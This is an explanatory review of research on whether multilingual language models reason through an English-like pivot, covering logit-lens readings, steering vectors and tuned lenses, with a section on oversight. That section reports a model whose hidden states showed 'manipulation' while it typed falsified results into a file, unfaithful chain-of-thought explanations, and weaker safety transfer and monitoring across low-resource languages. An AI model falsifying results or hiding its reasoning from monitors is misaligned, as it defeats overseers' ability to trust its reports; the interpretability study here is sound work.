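# Do language models reason through an English-like pivot, and what does that mean for oversight?

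## What would it mean for a model to reason through English?

Large language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Developers train most of them mainly on English, but the models also answer questions in French, Chinese or Swahili. When researchers look inside a model while it handles one of these languages, they often find that the words that best match its internal state are English in the middle of the computation and switch to the user's language only near the end. Many people conclude that the models think in English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, quote an Estonian news report in which the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian".

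The claim matters for oversight, which means checking what a model does and keeping it from causing harm. To test the claim, we need to define "thinking in English" for a network that holds only numbers between its first and last steps.

### One French prompt, from input to output

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-70B the words *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'* ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"), and the model continued with *eau* ("water").

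A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. English words are often single tokens, but words in other languages are more often split. Among the simple words that Wendler and colleagues chose for their tests, 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and only 13% of the Russian were single tokens. The network has to combine the pieces of a split word before it can do much with the word.

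Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers, from a lookup table. From here on the model keeps one vector for every token position, the hidden state, and updates it in a series of stages, the layers. The largest Llama 2 has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers. A layer takes in the hidden states at its own position and all earlier ones, computes an update and adds it:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

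Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is what layer $j$ computes. Each layer adds its output to the previous hidden state, so the hidden states at a position form a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

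At the position of *l'*, the first hidden state encodes little beyond that one token. Successive layers add information about the boat and the sailing from earlier positions. The prediction also depends on French grammar, because the shortened article *l'* can only precede a vowel sound, so *eau* or *océan* may follow but *mer* ("sea") and *lac* ("lake") may not. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding, a matrix that produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. That completes one forward pass. The model then adds *eau* to the text and runs again for the next token.

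Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can apply the unembedding to a middle layer and see which tokens score highest there, a technique called the logit lens. When Schut and colleagues used it on the boat sentence, the nouns appeared in English first ("water" before *eau*), but grammatical words such as *du* and *le* did not.

A hidden state contains much more than a guess at the next word. Researchers can break it down into features, which are directions or learned units that each respond to one recognisable thing. Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of its Claude 3.0 Sonnet model. Some stood for a particular city or person and responded to pictures as well as to the name in many languages.

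### Why the training data raises the question

English made up 89.70% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. Most of the rest is labelled "unknown", a category that according to *MEXA* (2024) is partly programming code. Developers seldom publish such figures, but those available for other models also suggest that English predominates. *All Languages Matter* (2023) lists GPT-3's training text as 92.65% English, and *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) puts the multilingual share of Llama 3's at 8%.

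Llama 2 was trained on about 690 times as much English as Chinese. If it had to learn arithmetic, geography and common sense separately in each language, it would have had very little Chinese to learn them from. Translating into English, working there and translating back would need far less data, which Wendler and colleagues give as the intuitive reason to suspect a pivot. The absolute numbers weaken this argument somewhat. Llama 2's corpus contained two trillion tokens, and the 0.13% that was Chinese comes to 2.6 billion tokens, possibly enough to learn a good deal directly.

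### Three hypotheses

The word "water" in the middle of a French sentence fits more than one account of what the network is doing.

A **lexical English pivot** would mean that the model converts its input into English words, works on those words and translates the result back. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this most plainly in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, where the model understands the input, solves the task in English and generates the answer in the user's language. They make one exception for factual knowledge, which the model draws from several languages even though it reasons in English. The boat sentence shows that a strict version cannot be right, because the hidden state has to carry some French along with the English. English "the" has no shortened form, so a state that held only English words would have lost the reason why *mer* cannot follow.

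**A shared concept space.** Here the middle layers encode meanings that belong to no language in particular. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, give a simple form that such an encoding could take. The representation of a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ would be a sum,

$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

with the two parts in perpendicular subspaces, so that a change to one leaves the other alone. *Eau* would be WATER plus French. The space may be neutral, with WATER no nearer to one language's word than to another's, or it may lean towards English. Wendler and colleagues favour the leaning version, and call English a pivot in a semantic sense rather than a purely lexical one.

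*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions that help distinguish a shared space that is neutral between languages from one that leans towards English. In any shared space, the hidden state for a Chinese sentence should be more similar to the state for its English translation than to the state for an unrelated English sentence. If the space also leans towards English, the state for the Chinese version of "This paper is so hard to" should be closer to the English word "write" than to the Chinese word for it.

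**Separate processing in each language.** Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this possibility as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running in parallel. In Wu and colleagues' geometric terms, the model would divide the space of possible hidden states into non-overlapping regions and process each kind of data in its own region.

Researchers can also intervene in the middle layers. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observe what changes. Suppose one prompt asks the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. A researcher copies the hidden state that encodes BOOK from the first run into the second. If the model now writes "book" in Chinese, the two runs must have had a common format for concepts. *When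 Meanings Meet* (2026) argues that language-specific representations could not change the concept while leaving the output language as it was.

A more drastic test is to train a model without any English. The hypotheses then make the following predictions.

| Hypothesis | Words read from the middle layers | Swapping a concept between languages | A model trained without English |
|---|---|---|---|
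| Lexical English pivot | English, whatever the input language | Works, and the English word alone is enough | Another language has to serve as the pivot, or the scheme breaks down |
| Shared concept space, neutral | No single language ranks first | Works about equally well from any source language | Shared middle layers form all the same |
| Shared concept space, leaning towards English | English tends to rank first | Works, perhaps best from English | Shared middle layers form and lean towards whichever language dominates |
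| Separate processing | The language of the input | Fails, or brings the source language along with the concept | Each language keeps its own pathway |

An English reading from the middle layers and a successful swap both count against separate processing, but neither does much to distinguish a lexical pivot from a concept space that leans towards English. Both accounts predict that "water" will be at the top of the list and that two prompts about books will have something in common in the middle layers. They differ on what else the hidden state contains and on whether the model could carry on with only the English word. Even the English reading depends on the probe, meaning the tool used to read a property off a hidden state. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied different probes to the same hidden states and got different answers about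 the internal language.

English itself is probably incidental. Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, leans towards Chinese in its middle layers even when the input is English. In BLOOM, whose training data is more balanced, no language clearly dominated the middle layers, but translations still produced similar hidden states. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained a small model without any English, and it also formed shared middle layers (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, 2025). These results are evidence against the idea that sharing depends on English words. A looser lexical account, in which sharing depends on words from the model's dominant language, fits the Baichuan-2 result but is harder to reconcile with BLOOM.

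The hypotheses can also be partly true. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same internal circuitry for English and Chinese where the two grammars work alike, and different circuitry where they diverge. If so, the answer would depend on the task. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports that its models solved a task in an English-dominant mix of languages before switching to the target language. Other languages may also influence how a model represents English. In *Double Trouble* (2026), models trained on English plus a second language placed English concepts differently from models trained on English alone. For example, *wedding dress* shifted along a contrast between red and white. A shared space can evidently still be biased, and the bias can come from languages other than English.

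### History: language-neutral layers in encoder models

Researchers were studying the idea of a shared space around 2019, before today's chatbots, in encoders, which turn a whole text into vectors for tasks such as tagging or search and do not write continuations. The most studied was Google's multilingual BERT, or mBERT, which had 12 layers and was trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Its training included no language labels and no reward for treating translations alike. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, trained it to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, and it then labelled Hindi, in Devanagari script, with 91% accuracy. When it learned the task in English and was tested on Japanese, its accuracy was only 49%. They also computed the average shift between the hidden states of 5,000 English sentences and those of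 their German translations. In all but the bottom layers, adding this vector to an English sentence's hidden state brought it closest to the correct German one more than half the time, though accuracy declined in the last few layers. *XTREME* (2020), a multilingual benchmark, also found that the middle layers were best at matching sentences across languages. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, split mBERT's representations into a language-neutral part and a language-specific part. The language-specific part was substantial, since in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) a simple classifier could still identify a text's language from the vectors.

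### Implicit and explicit pivots

The pivot discussed so far is implicit. It would occur within a single forward pass, in hidden states that no user sees. English can also serve as an explicit pivot, in text. A developer can translate a Bengali question into English, have the model solve it and translate the answer back. Or the model can write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) in English before it answers in Bengali. According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), translating a question before solving it often helps with languages that have little training text.

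An explicit pivot takes place over many forward passes. The model generates English tokens and then processes them as input, and anyone with access to the text can check the translation. The language can also be chosen. The experiments in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) set it by starting the model's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the desired language, and the rest of the reasoning tended to follow in that language.

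That prefix controls the words the model writes, but not necessarily what its hidden states encode as it writes them. A chain of thought in Swahili could pass through English-leaning middle layers at every token. Some reasoning steps are never written down. In an experiment from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered 8 without mentioning a spider, but the researchers could read "spider" from its hidden states, and when they replaced it with "ant", the answer became 6.

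For the same reason, the success of explicit pivots is weak evidence for an implicit one. A model may solve more problems with an English chain of thought simply because it has had more practice reasoning in English. This explanation is compatible with all three hypotheses, including separate processing.

### What depends on the answer

Three oversight practices rest on assumptions about how languages relate inside a model. One is reading the chain of thought for signs of deception or harmful plans. This works only to the extent that the written reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects the computation behind the answer. Faithfulness can fail even in simple cases. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, but Anthropic found that it had combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit. If a model writes in Thai but computes in something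 closer to English, there is another way for the written reasoning to differ from the computation.

Overseers can read a model's internal features instead of relying on what it writes. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw "manipulation" appear in the hidden states as the model typed falsified results into a file. An overseer who learns to detect such a signal from English examples can reasonably hope to detect it in every language if the languages share a concept space. If the model processes languages separately, the English detector might miss the same intention in Swahili.

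Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, also happens largely in English, and developers rely on cross-lingual transfer, the tendency of training in one language to change behaviour in others. Dumas and colleagues note that English-only safety training does generalise, and that shared concepts would explain why. But models comply more often with harmful requests in low-resource languages, those with little text in the training data. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, looked for an internal counterpart to this gap in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model. In each of 31 languages, they extracted the direction that separates the model's normal assistant behaviour from role-play and measured its cosine similarity to the English one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two independent extractions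 in English had a similarity of 0.969. Spanish scored 0.911 and Swahili 0.378, so training that acts on the English direction may carry over largely intact to Spanish but much more weakly to Swahili.

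## What words appear in the middle layers?

Most of the evidence that models think in English comes from the logit lens. Let $h_n^{(j)}$ be the hidden state at the last position $n$ of the prompt after layer $j$, and $u_t$ the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. The lens then gives that token the probability

$$P\left(x_{n+1} = t \mid h_n^{(j)}\right) = \frac{\exp\left(u_t \cdot h_n^{(j)}\right)}{\sum_s \exp\left(u_s \cdot h_n^{(j)}\right)}$$

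after the model's usual final rescaling of the hidden state. The product $u_t \cdot h_n^{(j)}$ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, so the lens ranks tokens by how well they line up with the hidden state.

The lens needs no training, but it ranks tokens regardless of what the hidden state contains, and nothing in a model's training requires its middle layers to be readable through it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, cautions that readings from early layers can be poorly calibrated. It treats the lens as a test of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

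### From *fleur* to 花

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 four French words (*vertu*, *siège*, *neige* and *montagne*) with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* and an opening quotation mark, so the correct continuation is 花. In the smallest Llama 2, the last layer ranks 花 first, but in several middle layers the lens returns "flower". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains any English.

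To measure this over many prompts, they needed words that clearly belong to one language. Many tokens do not: "an" is common in English, French and German. They searched Llama 2's vocabulary for Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation, and kept 139. They then translated the list and dropped every word that began with the same token as its English equivalent, such as French *photographier*. That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Because the model can split a word in several ways, they defined the probability of a language $\ell$ as the total for all tokens that could begin its version $w_\ell$ of the correct word:

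$$P(\text{lang} = \ell) = \sum_{t \in \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P\left(x_{n+1} = t \mid h_n^{(j)}\right)$$

The sum for "flower" includes "f", "fl" and "flow". The totals for English and Chinese need not add up to one, since the model may assign a high probability to an unrelated token.

They used three tasks:

- **Translation**, as with *fleur*. There were 353 prompts with Chinese as the target and German, French or Russian as the source.
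- **Repetition**, in which the model sees four words each written twice and has to copy a fifth.
- **Cloze**, in which the model fills in the missing word of a definition after two solved examples. The definition of a flower describes something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens.

They ran all three on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers.

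The three model sizes behaved alike on the translation and cloze tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and rose sharply in the last five layers. The source language never appeared in the translation task, so a model translating *fleur* into Chinese went from nothing readable to "flower" to 花.

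Repetition is a useful check because copying a word requires no translation. English still came first for German, French and Russian, though less markedly. Wendler and colleagues suggest this is because the model must understand the prompt before it can recognise that the task is to copy. Chinese was the exception, rising together with English or faster. They attribute this to tokenization, since every Chinese word in the test was a single token and most Russian words were not. Their results for Estonian count against this explanation. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet in the copying task Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese had. When the model translated into Estonian, English led until the final layers. The task therefore seems to matter at least as much as the tokenization.

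### Three phases and token energy

For a closer look, Wendler and colleagues followed translations into Chinese through the 80 layers of the largest model and found three phases.

| Layers | Entropy of the lens reading | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

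Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability across tokens. Fourteen bits is equivalent to choosing among about 16,000 equally likely tokens, roughly half of the vocabulary, while one or two bits is equivalent to choosing among two to four. So by layer 41 the model has narrowed the next word to a few candidates, and the English one is the most likely.

Token energy measures how much of the hidden state bears on the choice of the next word at all. With $v$ tokens in the vocabulary, its square is

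$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(u_t, h)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and every token's output vector. The denominator is the same average between the token vectors themselves. A hidden state equal to an ordinary token's vector would score around 100%. The score is the square root of this ratio, so a score of 20% means that the hidden state's average squared cosine is 4% of an ordinary token's, because $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

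Wendler and colleagues base their main conclusion on this measure. In layers 41–70, while English led, the hidden state's energy was as low as it had been before any word was readable. If the model had translated *fleur* into "flower" and then started again from the English word, the hidden state should have looked much like a token, with high energy. Instead, most of it pointed in directions that barely affect the next-word scores, which leaves room for the context and for the instruction to answer in Chinese.

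On their account, the middle layers hold the concept FLOWER and this other information. "Flower" ranks first because training on so much English has left the English word's vector closer to the concept than the Chinese word's vector. The last ten layers turn the concept into 花 and discard information that isn't needed to predict the next word, and the energy rises. They therefore describe the middle layers as using concepts biased towards English rather than as translating.

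The measurement rules out a hidden state that consists almost entirely of an English output word. It is weaker evidence against a model that stores "flower" in a small part of the hidden state and uses the rest for information about the task. Token energy measures how much of the hidden state the lens cannot read, but not what that part contains. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about how their concept space is organised. Finding out what the later layers use requires changing the hidden state, for example by activation patching.

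### Whole sentences from four larger models

To test something closer to ordinary writing than single nouns in fixed prompts, Schut and colleagues had each of four models write 720 sentences from openings such as "They adopted a" in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For every word the model wrote, they collected the English words that the lens had decoded and asked GPT-4o to find the closest match and score it from 1 to 5. They counted a word as "routed" through English if its match scored 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation). They checked 100 of the judgments by hand.

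The share of routed words differed widely between models. The table shows this share for Mandarin, the number of languages the developers list for each model, and the average number of tokens per Mandarin target word.

| Model | Listed training languages | Mandarin words routed through English | Tokens per Mandarin word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% | 1.41 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 3.52 |
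| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% | 1.80 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% | 1.47 |

The average over all four languages was 68% for Mixtral and 55% for Llama. Models trained on more languages used English less. Tokenization does not explain the difference, since Gemma and Aya are at opposite ends of the table even though both split Mandarin words about as rarely. Aya relied on English least despite having half as many parameters as Llama, which counts against Schut and colleagues' suggestion that smaller models may rely on it more.

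Four models are too few to isolate the effect of the training mix, and the pattern does not hold within Llama. French and German, which Meta lists among its training languages, had routing shares of 57% and 58%. Dutch and Mandarin, which it does not list, had 51% and 55%. If training on a language let the model bypass English, French and German should have had the lower shares.

The scoring was also generous. In one of the worked examples given to GPT-4o, "how" counts as a close synonym of Dutch *waarop* ("on which"), from a list that also contains "hicks", "spiral" and "hometown". A routing share of 55% therefore means that for 55% of the words written, an English near-equivalent appeared somewhere among the decoded words, which does not show that English led throughout the middle layers.

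Homographs, words spelled the same in both languages, are a further difficulty. In one published example, Llama continues a Dutch sentence about people who grow their own food, and the lens returns "fruit". Schut and colleagues count this as a word chosen in English, but *fruit* is also Dutch. Their charts mark the share of routing that homographs could explain. In their word list they count 14 homographs between English and Dutch but none between English and German, apparently because German capitalises nouns such as *Bus*, *Film* and *Hand*, which are all on the German list.

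Nouns and verbs often went through English, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did. Some of this gap could come from how words were matched to English, since French *du* has no one-word English equivalent. That doesn't explain Dutch *en*, which means "and" but appeared without "and" before it in the same sentence about growing food. The lens also showed "growing" several tokens before the model wrote *kweken* ("to grow"), which Schut and colleagues take as a hint that the model plans content words ahead in English. If the model were translating finished English sentences, the small words should appear in English too.

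The lens also showed words that the models never output. While Llama wrote a harmless Dutch sentence about a woman shopping with her friends, its middle layers decoded to obscenities. The rate of explicit words was 18.35% in Dutch, against 6.25% in English, 8.13% in German and 11.25% in French. Schut and colleagues point out that Meta's safety training for this model covered the other three languages but not Dutch. But it didn't cover Mandarin either, and the Mandarin rate was only 7.19%, so missing safety training is at best a partial explanation.

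### Steering with English vectors

A word that the lens can decode may play no part in what the model does next. To test whether English representations influence the output, Schut and colleagues added steering vectors to the hidden state at layer $l$:

$$h_l(x) \leftarrow h_l(x) + \gamma v_l, \qquad v_l = h_l(\text{love}) - h_l(\text{hate})$$

In this example, the vector $v_l$ is the difference between the hidden states for sentences about love and sentences about hate, and $\gamma$ sets the steering strength. A second vector, such as Dutch minus English, steered the model towards the desired output language. Steering succeeded if the resulting sentence contained the target word and did not collapse into stuttering.

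They built topic vectors from sentences in each of the five languages. The English vectors generally worked best, even when compared with vectors from the output language itself. So a vector learned from English sentences can make a model write about the topic in Dutch, which would be hard to explain if the model processed the two languages separately.

Schut and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the concept space must be centred on English. They argue that vectors from all languages should work equally well in a universal space, but English vectors work better. They present this as a challenge to Wendler and colleagues, whom they interpret as defending a universal space.

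The argument assumes that sentences in every language give an equally good estimate of the concept's direction, which is doubtful. Llama was trained on far more English than Dutch, and its tokenizer uses an average of 1.39 tokens for the English target words and 2.09 for the Dutch. A noisier estimate would steer the model less well even if the direction itself were not specific to any language. The topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Two independent, equally noisy estimates of one direction would reach that figure if each had a similarity of about 0.89 to the true direction, because $0.89^2 \approx 0.8$. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the vectors became more similar when the researchers corrected for language. The researchers could separate noise from real differences between languages by using more sentences for Dutch than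 for English, until both vectors were equally reliable, and then comparing them again.

Another possible objection is that each language's results come from the layers where steering worked best. But this probably helped the other languages more than English, because English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer.

Their experiment with capital cities fits a shared space better than their headline conclusion does. Suppose that hidden states split into a concept and a language, as in the sum that Dumas and colleagues proposed. The prompt "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch version then share a part for Ottawa, and a blend of the two with weight $\alpha$ on the Dutch is

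$$\alpha\, h(\text{Dutch prompt}) + (1 - \alpha)\, h(\text{English prompt}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1 - \alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

The weights on Ottawa add up to one, so any mixture should preserve the answer while the output language changes. It mostly did. Accuracy on blended states stayed between the accuracies for the two languages. If the languages used separate formats, a halfway blend would be expected to produce nonsense. All the models tended most towards English answers, which Schut and colleagues take as further evidence of an English-centred space. But they also note that models often answer in English when prompted in other languages, so the preference could arise in the last layers, which determine the output words.

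The two groups disagree less than this dispute suggests. Wendler and colleagues never claimed that the concept space was neutral, and if a shared space leans towards English, we should expect "flower" to rank first and English vectors to steer best. Schut and colleagues suggest that the choice of task may explain the difference, since a prompt with one correct next token differs from an open sentence with many good continuations. They also found a difference between content words and grammatical words, which the earlier prompts about single nouns could not have revealed.

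### Models trained on Japanese

Baichuan-2's lean towards Chinese suggested that the language in the middle layers follows the training data, and models specialised in Japanese allow a closer test. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three models of 13 billion parameters. Llama 2's training data was about 0.1% Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese. LLM-jp-3 was trained from the start on a roughly even mix of English (45.8%) and Japanese (48.6%). Many of the 166 test words were several tokens long, so the researchers fed in each word one token at a time and multiplied the probabilities the lens gave at a particular layer.

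When the models filled in missing words in Japanese definitions, Llama 2's middle layers decoded to English. Swallow's middle layers decoded to a mixture of English and Japanese, usually with English ahead, and LLM-jp-3's decoded to Japanese with hardly any English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that Swallow's further training added only 100 billion tokens to Llama 2's two trillion. Over both stages, Swallow saw about 1.8 trillion tokens of English and 92 billion of Japanese, a ratio of roughly 20 to 1, yet Japanese still became prominent in its middle layers. Recent training evidently affects these layers more than its share of the total text would suggest.

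The language in the middle layers can be one that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the models translated French *préparation* into Chinese (准备), the English fragment "prepar" appeared in Llama 2's middle layers, 準備 appeared in LLM-jp-3's, and both appeared in Swallow's. 準備 is both the Japanese and the traditional Chinese spelling, but it is probably Japanese here because LLM-jp-3 had little training text in any language other than English and Japanese.

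In the 2024 study, the balanced model's middle layers favoured Japanese words when the output was Chinese and English words when it was French. Zhong and colleagues later described a "Probabilistic Cascade", in which the probability of a language similar to the source peaks first, then that of one similar to the target, and finally that of the target itself. This is hard to reconcile with a single fixed pivot.

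They also tested models specialised in Chinese, French and Arabic, again comparing models given further training in a language with models trained on a balanced mix from the start. The results were broadly similar, except that Lucie, which was trained on nearly equal amounts of English and French, sometimes favoured English words. However, many English words are also French words, and the researchers say this overlap is a flaw in their French test.

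Middle layers that favour one country's language may also favour answers that are true of that country. Zhong and colleagues asked models, in Japanese, which month the Japanese school year starts in. The answer is April, the fourth month. Llama 2's middle layers favoured nine, for September, when American schools start, rather than an English translation of the correct answer. The correct number overtook nine only in later layers. Nine appeared in only one layer of Swallow and did not appear in LLM-jp.

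The later study used 49 questions about "our country" that didn't name it. When the questions were in Japanese, Llama 2 preferred American answers through most of its middle layers and ended up giving English as the official language. The Japanese models favoured Japanese answers from earlier layers on. When the questions were in English, all three models favoured American answers. The sample is small, and "our country" is ambiguous for a model that has no country, but the result suggests that a model's lean towards one language can affect the content of its answers as well as the wording.

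The 2024 study also tried to isolate the change from the middle-layer language to the output language. For 30 pairs of English and Japanese words, the researchers subtracted Swallow's hidden state at layer 26, where English usually led, from its hidden state at layer 40, the last, and averaged the differences into one vector. Adding this vector to a hidden state from layer 26 changed the top tokens from English words to Japanese words with the same meaning. The vector was large in only a few of its 5,120 dimensions, which suggests that a small part of the hidden state encodes the language and the rest encodes the meaning. The researchers illustrate the effect with an example but report no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably adding the vector changes the language, or whether it works for words outside the 30 pairs.

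### Newer open models

Studies from 2026 also find the English phase in current models, but it is weaker in those with more multilingual training. Bayazit and colleagues repeated the single-word tasks on Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. In translations between languages other than English, Llama 2 gave the English word a high probability across many layers. Aya did this less, and Apertus did it least, moving to the target language earlier. Other probes of the same hidden states find less English.

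In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) applied the lens to the first token of the chain of thought in three related reasoning models: Qwen-3-8B, a Swallow version of it trained further on Japanese, and CAT-Thinking, which Jinnai trained from the Swallow version to reason only in Japanese. On a set of English science questions, Qwen-3 turned to English earliest of the three. The two Japanese-trained models followed similar paths until the last few layers, where Swallow moved to English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it. Many of the non-English tokens in Qwen-3 and Swallow looked Chinese, which would fit Qwen's origins, but Chinese and Japanese share so many characters that Jinnai could not count them separately.

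In CAT-Thinking, the decoded tokens looked mostly Japanese from early layers on, and Jinnai concludes that the switch of language is more than a surface effect. But Jinnai also found that, on the same science questions, CAT-Thinking began its reasoning with some version of one stock phrase, asking whether it had permission to solve the problem, 99.6% of the time. This weakens the conclusion, because a model that nearly always starts the same way can settle on its first token early, whatever language it uses for the problem itself. Readings from the middle of the reasoning would be more informative.

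Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B in *Language Defaults Before Content*. As the model translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the total probability of English function words such as articles rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. Some of this may have carried over from the prompt, since the source sentence was in English. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5–10% until layer 23 and then climbed to 97%.

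Words in Latin letters before that point may not be English. *The Latin Substrate* reports fragments of romanised words (words from languages that use another script, spelled in Latin letters) in the last ten layers of its models. Qian and Scherrer describe the middle of the network as defaulting to English and other well-resourced languages written in Latin script.

They also found by activation patching that, in Gemma 3, a general signal to write in English took effect at layer 16, and the content of the particular sentence only at layer 17. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order, though the two stages were less distinct in Llama. This order complicates Wendler and colleagues' explanation. If "flower" ranks first only because the concept FLOWER lies close to it, English should appear with the concept, not before it. Some of the English in the middle layers may instead reflect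 a default output language that the model selects before it determines the content and later overrides.

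## How much of the English signal comes from the probe?

The logit lens ranks words by comparing a hidden state with the model's output vectors. An English word may rank first because of the state, the arrangement of those vectors, or both, so the lens can produce English even from a state with no English in it.

### A worked example

Suppose that hidden states have two numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens, "flower" and 花. The first number stands for language, with English negative and Chinese positive. The second is the strength of the concept FLOWER. All the numbers in this example are invented. The two output vectors have length 1:

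$$u_{\text{en}} = (-0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad u_{\text{zh}} = (0.8,\ 0.6)$$

The English vector has the larger concept component, 0.8 compared with 0.6. Wendler and colleagues use a similar sketch to illustrate their own explanation of the English phase.

A hidden state that encodes only the concept is $h = (0, 10)$. Its score for "flower" is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, and its score for 花 is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The lens converts these scores into a probability of 88% for the English word.

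| Hidden state | Numbers | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only | (0, 10) | 8.0 | 6.0 | 88% |
| Concept, slightly Chinese | (1, 10) | 7.4 | 6.8 | 65% |
| Concept, more Chinese | (3, 10) | 6.2 | 8.4 | 10% |
| Faint copy of the English word | (−1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 88% |

The second state already points partly towards Chinese, but the lens still ranks English first. The ranking changes only when the language component exceeds about 1.43. A lexical pivot might produce the last state, which contains a weak copy of the English output vector and has everything else in directions the lens cannot read. The lens gives this state exactly the same probabilities as the pure concept.

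The lens's arithmetic is correct here, since the output vector for "flower" is better aligned with the concept than the vector for 花. But that alignment doesn't show that the model has selected an English word or that later layers will use one.

### The tuned lens and its dilemma

The logit lens also leaves out part of the computation. If $m$ is the last layer, the final hidden state is the one at layer $j$ plus everything that later layers add:

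$$h^{(m)} = h^{(j)} + \sum_{k=j+1}^{m} f_k$$

The logit lens treats the sum of the later layers' updates as zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with this. Later layers may add nearly the same vector to every hidden state, which the lens leaves out. Layers may also represent the same information in different directions, so that a middle-layer state no longer matches the output vectors.

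"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measured the logit lens's distortion by averaging its probabilities over many texts and comparing the result with the average for the final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of a very small and a much larger Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, which is a reason for caution about any logit lens reading from BLOOM.

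A constant bias toward some tokens could inflate the English signal. Once the concept FLOWER is active, this bias could lift "flower" above the correct Chinese word, but it would not explain why the lens ranks "flower" above other English words.

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which adjusts the hidden state before it applies the unembedding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_j(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_j h + b_j)$$

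Each layer has its own matrix $A_j$ and vector $b_j$. Training fits only these, not the model, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens had a much smaller bias than the logit lens and predicted text better. Belrose and colleagues also looked for the directions that most affected its readings and removed them from the model's hidden states. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output too, so the tuned lens picks up information that the model uses.

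The tuned lens's training target is a problem when testing for an English pivot. When a model translates *fleur* into Chinese, its final prediction is 花, so the tuned lens learns to predict 花 from the middle layer. Wendler and colleagues did not use the tuned lens because they expected this training to "optimize away" any English stage.

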